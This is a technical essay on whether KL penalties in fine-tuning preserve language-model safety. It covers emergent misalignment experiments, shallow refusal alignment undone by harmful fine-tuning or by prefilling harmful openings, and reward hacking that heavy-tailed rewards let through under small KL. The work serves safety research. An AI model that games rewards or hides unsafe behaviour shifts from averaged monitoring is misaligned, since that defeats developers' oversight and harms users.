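Cho and colleagues apply the ideal solution directly to safety. They model generation in two stages: the model picks a general pattern of response, which they call a token path, and then writes the tokens. For each prompt $x$ they assume that a path $k$ has a fixed probability of success, $g_x(k)$, and a fixed probability of being safe, $s_x(k)$. Their optimal-policy theorem is the reward-tilted reference applied to paths:

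$$p_\star(k\mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(k\mid x)\,w_x(k)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w_x(k) = e^{g_x(k)/\beta}.$$

From this they derive a bound on safety drift, the change in the probability of a safe response:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s_x]\Big| \leq \frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s_x, w_x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w_x]}.$$

The proof in fact shows that the two sides are equal. With the 0.5 reward error at $\beta = 0.1$, refusals have weight 1 and compliant responses have weight 148. Dividing the covariance, about −1.46, by the average weight, about 2.47, shows that the probability of a safe response falls by 0.59, from 99% to 40%, as calculated earlier. The formula gives the exact drop, but we can use it to conclude that the drop is small only if we already know that reward and safety are nearly unrelated on the prompt.

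The covariance is zero if success and safety are statistically independent, so safety stays unchanged. Cho and colleagues expect well-designed rewards to make the two independent, for example by giving zero reward outside the target task. But independence can fail within the target task. Suppose on some coding prompt the reference model writes a correct and secure program 20% of the time, a program that passes the tests but has a security hole 5% of the time, and harmless code that fails the tests the other 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, almost all the probability moves to programs that pass, and the share with a security hole rises from 5% to 20%.

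For cases without independence, they offer the chi-squared bound, $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_\star\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, where $\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)^2/Q(y) - 1$. For the flip from 1% to 90% compliance this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{0.01} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.99} - 1} \approx \sqrt{80.0} \approx 8.9.$$

A probability can't change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative here. With two outcomes and a starting rate of 1%, the bound is always about ten times the true change, and it becomes uninformative once compliance passes 11%. A small change to the proof (subtracting the average of $s_x$ before applying the same inequality) would give 0.89, the exact change. But even this sharper bound needs a limit on the chi-squared divergence for each prompt. A limit on KL does not provide one, because chi-squared is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$ and can be much larger.

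The experiments compare six models trained with verifiable rewards, and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The test prompts comprise 1,000 varied harmful requests (I-BeaverTails), 178 requests for hate speech (I-CoNa), 40 on controversial topics (I-Controversial), 100 on physical safety (I-PhysicalSafety) and 100 harmful questions (Q-Harm). Pooled over all six models, reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8. Weighting the published rates by the size of each prompt set gives the results for individual models:

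| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code (GRPO) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
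| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The pooled improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave unsafe responses to most of the prompts even before training. The unsafe rate rose in the other four runs. The statistically clearest increase on a single prompt set was on I-BeaverTails for the 32B model, from 9.9% to 15.7%, or nearly four standard errors. A second classifier, which scores harm from 0 to 4, also rated that model as more harmful on this set after training, but rated the code model as less harmful. Cho and colleagues tested whether harm increased on average across all the runs, so their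 test can miss increases in some of them.

Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning from the same 32B model, but it also changed the model's abilities far less. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the starting model scored 13.3%, the reinforcement-learning run 16.7%, and the two supervised models 60.0% and 53.3%. Another reinforcement-learning run, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, produced a larger gain, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% to 90.2%. But that run followed the recipe of *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which starts from base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, so there was little safety behaviour to lose. None of the reported results combines a well-aligned starting model with a large gain in the domain.

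Cho and colleagues used a tiny penalty in the runs they trained themselves, with $\beta$ set to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. Even at 0.001, a reward advantage of less than 0.002 for complying would be enough to push the ideal solution past 5% compliance. The damage was therefore probably limited more by early stopping and a reward that didn't favour harmful answers than by the KL term. The training prompts were also all mathematics problems, so the objective didn't directly limit responses to harmful requests, and any change in those responses had to come through the shared weights.

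## Evidence that a global penalty blocks wanted domain change

The second premise is that the change a developer wants in the domain requires a large KL divergence. If so, a penalty strong enough to help safety should also make the model learn less of its new task. Kaczér and colleagues measured both effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for some tests the 32B version, on harmful and harmless tasks, with and without a KL penalty. They trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) in one pass over the data. They computed the KL term only on the training data and set λ to 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

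### Arithmetic with swapped operators

The penalty did the most damage on OpSwap, a set of arithmetic exercises that Kaczér and colleagues built to require a large change from the reference model. By ordinary rules, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. If + means "multiply" and × means "add", it equals 8. Tier 0 keeps the ordinary meanings, tier 1 exchanges + and ×, and tiers 2 and 3 reassign all four operators. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

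| Training | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| Supervised, KL penalty | 48.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

On the three altered tiers, the model trained with the penalty scored exactly the same as the untrained model. It beat both other models on ordinary arithmetic, so the penalty didn't stop learning in general.

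The complete failure is a little surprising, because λ = 0.1 looks too weak to cause it. Take one position in an answer where the demonstrations always use a token to which the reference model gives probability $p$. If the tuned model gives it probability $q$, the penalised loss at that position is

$$-\ln q + \beta\Big[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big],$$

which is lowest where

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta q}.$$

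If the reference model produces the demonstrated token once in 10,000 times, the best $q$ is about 89% at $\beta = 0.1$, 14% at $\beta = 1$ and 2% at $\beta = 10$. So at $\beta = 0.1$, a fully trained model should have learned most of the new arithmetic.

One possible explanation is that a single pass over the data was too short. Another is that the KL term was weighted more heavily than λ suggests. Kaczér and colleagues' loss formula does not specify whether the KL term is summed or averaged over tokens. If the code averages the ordinary loss but sums the KL, then λ = 0.1 acts like 1 on a ten-token answer and like 10 on a hundred-token answer. The OpSwap result is therefore good evidence that a KL penalty can block a task completely, but it is little help in predicting which value of β would do so in someone else's code. The scores are also only for λ = 0.1, and a weaker penalty might have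 let the model learn.

A smaller experiment shows the effect on individual tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out its working, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. The model got most of the working right on the longer numbers, but it made errors at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. A mistake at one of these tokens always made the final answer wrong. With a standard KL penalty, the probability of the correct token at these points rose during training but kept falling back to its starting level.

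To fix this, Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the pretrained model's certainty, measured as $(H_{\max} - H)/H_{\max}$, where $H$ is the entropy (the spread) of its predictions. The pretrained model was less certain at the critical tokens, so the penalty was weaker there. The probabilities of the correct tokens then rose and stayed high, and the model learned the task much better. This weighting probably wouldn't help with OpSwap, because a model that has always seen + mean addition is likely to be confident about it. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not address overconfidence.

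### Learning to give harmful answers

Another test of how much the penalty blocks uses the four datasets that induce emergent misalignment. Code is the insecure-code dataset from Betley and colleagues' original experiment. Legal, Medical and Security consist of innocent questions with subtly harmful answers, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote. Kaczér and colleagues trained on 5,400 examples from each dataset. They measured emergent misalignment on the general questions and in-domain learning on 30 held-out questions from the same dataset, in both cases by counting answers that were misaligned but coherent.

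No sensible developer wants a model that gives bad legal advice. Here the harmful answers stand in for any behaviour that the training data teach and the reference model resists. These are the rates for the 7B model, in percent:

| Dataset | Emergent misalignment, no penalty | With KL penalty | In-domain learning, no penalty | With KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
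| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut emergent misalignment by 91% or 92% on every dataset, which is a strong result because the KL term was never computed on the general questions. But it also removed between 31% and 62% of the in-domain behaviour. The 32B model showed a similar pattern on Code, where emergent misalignment fell from 4.2% to zero and in-domain learning fell from 56.7% to 23.2%.

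Adjusting the penalty strength λ helped on one dataset. At λ = 0.03, the 7B model kept nearly all its in-domain learning on Code (50.2%), with only 0.5% emergent misalignment. On Legal, the same strength left emergent misalignment at 18.4%. At λ = 0.3, emergent misalignment was below 0.1% on all four datasets, but in-domain learning was at most 7.5%. A developer could tune λ for each job, but would have to measure emergent misalignment each time. On Legal, none of the five strengths tested kept most of the learning while removing most of the misalignment.

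All these figures come from single runs. The paper lists the Legal result at λ = 0.1 twice, with emergent misalignment of 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in the other, and in-domain learning of 8.7% and 9.2%. Noise of about that size could not explain the drop on Code from 51.6% to 25.7%.

A more serious problem is that the wanted and unwanted changes are closely related. A model that gives harmful medical answers may differ little internally from one that gives harmful answers in general, so anything that suppresses one behavior could suppress the other. We therefore can't use the losses in these four domains to estimate how much the penalty would hinder learning on a harmless task.

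### Faroese questions and school mathematics

Kaczér and colleagues also used FoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. They chose it as a realistic, harmless task that was likely to be new to the model. Before fine-tuning, the model got none of the answers exactly right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%.

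It is less certain that the penalty helped. In a rerun with five random seeds, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but the rerun's published results don't include the KL penalty. Still, the single KL run is more than five standard deviations above that average, so the penalty is unlikely to have done much harm.

The starting score of zero may also exaggerate how far the model had to move. The answers in this kind of test are phrases from the passage, and exact matching gives no credit for a correct phrase inside a longer sentence. Some of the training may therefore have taught the model to copy the right phrase and stop, which requires much less KL divergence than learning a language.

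Reinforcement learning on GSM8K gave a graded result. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 problems to reason before answering, and averaged accuracy on 100 held-out problems over three seeds:

| KL penalty strength β | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 66.3% |
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% |

The loss of three points at β = 0.1 is about as large as the standard deviation across the unpenalised runs (2.9 points), so it could be due to chance. At β = 0.3 the penalty removed about half the gain, and at β = 1.0 it removed all of it.

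Here too the penalty was stricter in practice than the ideal solution suggests. If a correct answer earned one point more than a wrong one, the reward-tilted reference would answer 84% of the problems correctly even at β = 1. In this experiment the difference was up to 3.5 points. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers, and one pass over 1,000 problems may not reach the optimum. If a developer sets β from the formula, the model could therefore learn much less than expected.

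### Selected safety data instead of a penalty

Kaczér and colleagues got better results by leaving the objective alone and adding data. They took harmless questions with good answers from WildGuardMix, an existing instruction dataset, and looked for the answers that best separate an aligned model from misaligned ones. They scored each example by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon},$$

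where $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the answer, under several deliberately misaligned models or under the aligned one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. A high score means that the aligned model finds the answer natural and the misaligned models don't. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top examples were refusals, and these made the tuned model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out by keyword.

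They mixed in the highest-scoring examples, equal to 5% of the training set. On the 7B model this reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, slightly more than the KL penalty did, and left in-domain learning almost untouched:

| Dataset | Emergent misalignment | In-domain learning | In-domain learning with KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 0.3% | 52.8% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 0.8% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
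| Medical | 1.5% | 52.4% | 35.8% |
| Security | 1.3% | 18.2% | 6.6% |

The model also learned the altered arithmetic, scoring between 32.5% and 38.5% on the three tiers where the KL penalty had prevented all learning. On Faroese it scored 40.3%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. In the GSM8K experiment, the researchers alternated reinforcement learning with batches from WildGuard, and accuracy was 91.3% at a 5% share. They did not report the selection step for this experiment.

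Selected safety data still left 11% to 15% of the 7B model's answers to the general questions incoherent. With the KL penalty, at most 2.3% were incoherent, close to the untrained model's 1.1%. Most of the incoherence came from the harmful training data, since the undefended models were incoherent 11% to 23% of the time. Randomly chosen examples did worse than selected ones on all four datasets, with 13% to 26% of answers incoherent.

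The 32B results are also less favourable to selected data. At a 5% share, it left emergent misalignment at 7.9% on Medical, compared with 2.5% for the KL penalty, and the models trained with it were incoherent more often than undefended models on Medical and Security. Raising the share to 20% reduced emergent misalignment on Medical to 1.2%. The KL penalty might still be the better choice for a developer who cares more about reliable prose than about learning a strange new task.

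### The InstructGPT comparison

OpenAI's researchers had compared a stronger penalty with extra data four years earlier, when they trained InstructGPT, though they aimed to preserve general abilities rather than safety. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when the prompt included worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 65.9, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered it to 52.0. On DROP, which requires reasoning over a passage, the corresponding scores were 35.3, 35.9 and 27.8. On these two tests, most or all of the decline came during reinforcement learning, the stage with the penalty.

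To restore the lost performance, the researchers raised the KL coefficient for a 1.3-billion-parameter model as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. These runs used the pretrained model as the reference, so the penalty pulled directly towards the model whose abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

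Mixing in pretraining data restored the 1.3B model's performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, with little loss of reward, when the coefficient on the pretraining term was 20 or above. The researchers chose 27.8 for every model size, and the largest model then scored 69.9 on SQuADv2 and 33.3 on DROP. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode, which doubled the training time.

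The researchers kept the KL penalty. Human raters gave poor scores to models trained with a coefficient of 0 or 2, and preferred models trained with values around 0.01 to 0.02. With a learned reward model, some penalty was useful for its original purpose. But it did not work for preserving reading comprehension as well, because a penalty strong enough to help a little also blocked the training the researchers wanted.

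### Recent recipes that shrink or drop the penalty

Developers give different reasons for leaving the KL term out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system that later recipes often follow, drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is "not necessary". *Olmo 3* (2025) says more directly that removing the term allows freer updates, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also leaves it out, and notes that recent large open systems have converged on this choice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained without a reference model simply because two models wouldn't fit in the memory of its two GPUs.

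Other papers keep a very small penalty. *Euston* (2026) trains an 8B model to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims, and uses a coefficient of 0.001 so that the model can move freely. With a reward of 0 or 1, the penalty for 1,000 nats of divergence then equals the reward for one correct answer. The paper therefore treats a separate test of general ability as essential. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that 0.0001 worked better than 0.001 on competition mathematics.

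These choices are only weak evidence that the penalty blocks learning, because a recipe usually changes several things at once. *Echo Chamber* (2025) is more informative. It trained small models on a mixture of mathematical texts and then applied reinforcement learning, and the models converged on one answer format, short Python programs. They made this switch and performed about equally well with a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.001, so removing the small penalty gained nothing on that task. Only a high coefficient prevented the switch.

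There is also evidence for keeping a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to training collapse, and a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented it. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Those trained without the penalty did better on mathematical reasoning at most steps but eventually began to decline, while the penalised models kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout.

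In long runs, the penalty can become stricter even though β stays fixed. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the KL term because it stabilises training and preserves variety, but found that the term came to dominate the loss as the model moved away from the reference, which shrank the updates. It therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference periodically, to prevent sudden large changes while allowing gradual ones.

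Resetting the reference gives up much of the protection for safety behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that after $i$ rounds of full training, the ideal solution is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same ideal endpoint as one at β = 0.1. With the reward error of 0.5 from earlier, compliance with harmful requests would again rise from 1% to about 60%, even though each reset returns the measured KL to zero. In the paper's experiments, resets still did better than lowering β.

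With a learned reward, there may be no KL weight that works well. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which tested training methods on number puzzles, found that a strong penalty impeded learning and a weak one let performance drop. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge model with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight.

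The reasons for dropping the KL term concern learning, stability and memory. They don't show that the reference model's other behaviour will be preserved without it. DAPO's reason supports a narrower conclusion than "not necessary". If the model has to move far from the reference to reason well, a penalty that stops it hinders learning, but the developer may still want to keep some of the old model's behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the theoretical point that with β = 0 the objective doesn't depend on the original model, which leaves room for catastrophic forgetting.

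### Where the penalty is too strict

Whether the penalty blocks a task seems to depend less on how new the task is than on how strongly the reference model favors conflicting outputs. Faroese is unfamiliar, but the reference model probably doesn't strongly favor anything that conflicts with a correct Faroese answer. In OpSwap, it strongly favors a conflicting output at every altered operator. Under the single-token formula with β = 1, a token that the reference model already uses 10% of the time rises to about 47%, while one that it uses once in 10,000 times reaches only 14%.

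A global KL penalty is therefore most likely to hinder tasks that give familiar things a new meaning or reverse a default. Examples might include a company's programming language that borrows Python's syntax but changes what it does, or a legal style guide that forbids phrases the model almost always uses. Long reinforcement-learning runs are also at risk, because the penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model. The same is true of domains where the wanted behaviour resembles what safety training suppressed, such as writing exploits for an authorised security test, because the wanted and unwanted changes both move the model away from the reference.

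A global KL penalty may interfere much less with ordinary domain adaptation. If the reference model already succeeds some of the time, as it did on GSM8K, a moderate penalty interferes little. Kaczér and colleagues regard the effect on real-world tasks as an open question, and a single run on Faroese isn't enough to answer it. Before training, a developer can roughly check for trouble by computing the probability the reference model assigns to each token of the demonstrations. A few very improbable tokens on which the answer depends are a worse sign than many slightly improbable ones, even if the two sets of demonstrations have the same average.

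## Large changes hidden by averaging over prompts, tokens and responses

The third premise is that safety prompts have so little weight in the average that a large change on them barely shows. A KL figure also averages over the responses a model might give to each prompt and, in many implementations, over the tokens of each response. Any of these averages can hide a large change in behaviour.

### What an average guarantees about rare prompts

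Suppose a developer knows only that the tuned model's KL from the reference model averages $\kappa$ nats over all prompts. KL is never negative, so if a share $s$ of the prompts each diverge by at least $t$ nats, those prompts alone add at least $s \times t$ to the average. It follows that

$$s \leq \frac{\kappa}{t},$$

which is Markov's inequality. With an average of 10 nats, at most half the prompts can diverge by 20 nats or more, and at most 1% by 1,000 nats or more. For the flip from 1% to 90% compliance in the numerical example, which costs at least 3.82 nats, the inequality gives a share of 2.6. Since no share can exceed 1, this rules out nothing.

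Pinsker's inequality turns KL into a statement about behaviour. On any one prompt, the probability of a given kind of response, such as compliance, can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If safety prompts have share $\rho$, the average KL on them is at most $\kappa/\rho$, because the other prompts can't contribute less than zero. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so the unsafe rate can change by at most

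$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2\rho}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.001$, this bound on the change in a probability reaches 1 when $\kappa = 0.002$. Above that value of $\kappa$ the bound is uninformative, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. With an average of 10 nats, for example, the bound is 71.

The same bound can be useful for common prompts. If the average KL is 0.02 nats, behaviour on a group that makes up half the prompts can change by at most 14 percentage points. The limit rises to 32 points for a group with a 10% share and to 100 points for one with a 1% share. A very small average KL is therefore good evidence that a model's typical behaviour is intact.

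Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound when the starting rate is close to zero. To guarantee that compliance rises by no more than four points, it requires an average KL of at most 0.0000032 nats. The two-outcome formula allowed about 13 times as much for a rise from 1% to 5%. No inequality can improve on that formula from the average alone, because a model whose divergence is all on safety prompts can reach the limit exactly. To get a tighter bound, the developer has to know where the divergence falls.

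### Maximum and average KL

A limit on the largest KL over all prompts would avoid this problem. If the KL is at most $m$ nats on every prompt, the probability of any given behaviour on a prompt changes by at most $\sqrt{m/2}$, however rare the prompt is.

Theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning often use this maximum. Trust-region policy optimisation (Schulman et al., 2015) limits how far each update can move a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The proof that its updates improve the policy relies on the largest KL over all states (the situations in which the policy might act). The practical algorithm limits the average KL instead, because constraining every state separately would be unworkable.

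Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, make the same substitution. Their method trains simulated agents from recordings, some of which show unsafe behaviour. If $\pi_U$ is the policy that produced the recordings, they prove that a new policy $\pi$ earns at least

$$J(\pi) \geq J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)},$$

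where $J$ is expected total reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can matter. They then replace the maximum with an average over the recorded states, which makes the problem tractable. The bound no longer follows from the quantity they minimise, since one rare state can diverge greatly while the average stays small. Burnwal and colleagues don't depend on KL for safety, though. They put a separate limit on a learned measure of unsafe behaviour.

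For a language model, a state is a prompt together with the response so far. There are far too many states to check, so a developer who samples some learns only that the true maximum is at least the largest value found. A limit on the maximum that is strict enough for safety prompts would also block the domain shift, like the per-prompt cap discussed earlier.

### Safety decisions in the first few tokens

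The flip to 90% compliance produces a KL divergence of 3.82 nats per response, or about 0.008 nats per token in a 500-token response. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried 48 combinations of ordinary fine-tuning settings on one model, and most ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting model. A developer who saw 0.008 in a log would probably conclude that almost nothing had changed, even if the log covered only safety prompts.

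The training objective of Sabbaghi and colleagues divides each response's KL by its length, which weakens the penalty on long responses relative to short ones. Raising $\beta$ would offset dividing every KL figure by the same number, but it wouldn't remove this difference. If the reference model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and the fine-tuned model always complies, the fine-tuned model diverges by at least 4.61 nats per response. That minimum is 0.09 nats per token for 50-token answers and 0.009 for 500-token answers, so the penalty is ten times weaker for detailed harmful answers than for brief ones.

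Averaging over tokens also hides where the change occurs. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took base models, which have had no safety training, and forced them to begin with the same sort of phrase. These are the shares of harmful responses:

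| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can already continue a refusal once one has been started. Safety training can therefore make the model look safe by changing little more than how its responses begin.

To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers and computed the KL of the aligned model from its base model at each token position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few positions than later on. The later behaviour was also easy to elicit by supplying the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful response 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

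Fine-tuning can undo the refusals at the same positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the unsafe rate as training went on:

| Training steps | Unsafe rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

They sampled responses to harmful instructions from the tuned model and computed its KL from the aligned model at each position. Again, the KL was largest at the first few tokens. The aligned model gives a low probability to the opening tokens of the harmful demonstrations, so those tokens produce the largest losses and gradients.

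If all 3.82 nats of the flip came from the first five tokens, the KL over those tokens would average 0.76 nats, a hundred times the average over the full 500-token response. Logging KL by position would show this with little extra computation, since the trainer already computes the token values. But the log would have to include safety prompts, because a domain's usual style may also change how responses begin.

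Safety training can be designed to affect later tokens in a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions plus 256 artificial examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The KL from the base model rose at later positions, and starting the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens now led to a harmful response only 4.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the refusals.

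Reasoning models may be different, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded such models for explicitly assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, and making the two agree. They repeated the measurement by position and found that the KL of the aligned model from its base model stayed high throughout the responses on safety data. The safety behaviour in that model appears to extend beyond the opening, so a check on the first five tokens could miss later damage. However, they measured the change made by safety training, not what later fine-tuning would undo, and fine-tuning might change only the verdict while leaving most of the careful reasoning intact.

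In the same experiment, an average would have hidden a large change, in this case an improvement. The aligned model's KL on general data stayed very low, yet Sun and colleagues report that their method raised the share of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusals) that a 7B model handled safely from 53.2% to 98.4%. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose only from 92.8 to 93.1. Someone who measured KL mainly on general prompts would have seen little sign of the improvement, and could just as easily miss a similar loss of safety.

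### Rare responses with extreme rewards

Even on a single prompt, the usual KL penalty can miss a large relative change in a rare response. Suppose the reference model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million attempts and the tuned model gives it once in a thousand. The divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0059 \text{ nats}.$$

A thousandfold increase therefore adds less than a sixth as much KL divergence as a rise in compliance from 1% to 5%, which adds 0.0413 nats. A safety test that sampled 330 responses to this prompt would miss the dangerous answer about 72% of the time.

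*Catastrophic Goodhart* studies the case where such responses have extreme rewards. It writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error in the reward. The paper proves that if $U$ has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then for any target reward $M$ and any KL limit $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some model earns an average reward above $M$ while its KL divergence from the reference model stays below $\varepsilon$.

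The proof constructs this model by leaving the reference model almost unchanged. It raises the probability of a reward above some large threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so these responses alone add at least $t \times c/t = c$ to the average reward. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(U > t)},$$

and with a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. For example, let the reference model exceed a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and let $c$ be 10:

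| Threshold $t$ | Probability under reference model | Probability under tuned model | Reward added, at least | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |

If the true value has a light tail, so that extreme values are very rare, a small KL can't move its average far. The model's measured reward is then very high, while its real quality stays about the same. The problem is hard to notice because the model behaves just like the reference model nearly all the time.

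A KL penalty can still work with some faulty rewards. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, the best penalised model improves in true value. A reward limited to a fixed range, such as 0 or 1 from an automatic checker, can't have a heavy tail. Tests of two open reward models, with about 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, found no scores above 100 and no sign of heavy tails. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training will find one.

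For safety retention, the theorem is more relevant to the severity of harm than to the unsafe rate. An unsafe rate lies between 0 and 1, so a small enough KL on a prompt limits how much the rate can change there. But the unsafe rate counts a mild insult the same as a working recipe for a weapon. If harm has a heavy tail, expected harm could rise a lot while KL and the unsafe rate barely change.

One remedy is to limit the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities of every response. With a maximum ratio of 5, a 1% compliance rate could rise to at most 5%, and the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to at most five in a million. But the domain shift in the earlier example requires a ratio of about 22,000, so a single limit for all prompts, like a single KL cap, would be either too strict to allow that shift or too weak to keep compliance low.

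### The order of the two models

All the figures for the flip so far put the tuned model first, which is the usual order. With the reference model first, the same flip costs less:

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.9} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.1} \approx -0.05 + 2.27 = 2.22 \text{ nats}.$$

For the same starting rate of 1%, the two directions compare as follows:

| Compliance after fine-tuning | Tuned model first (nats) | Reference model first (nats) |
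| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 4.59 | 6.78 |
| 99.9999% | 4.61 | 13.6 |

With the tuned model first, the divergence on the two outcomes levels off at 4.61 nats as refusals vanish, because the average leaves out refusals that the tuned model no longer gives. With the reference model first, the divergence grows without limit, so it strongly penalizes the complete loss of refusals. But it gives a smaller penalty than the other order for any rise in compliance that stops short of 99%.

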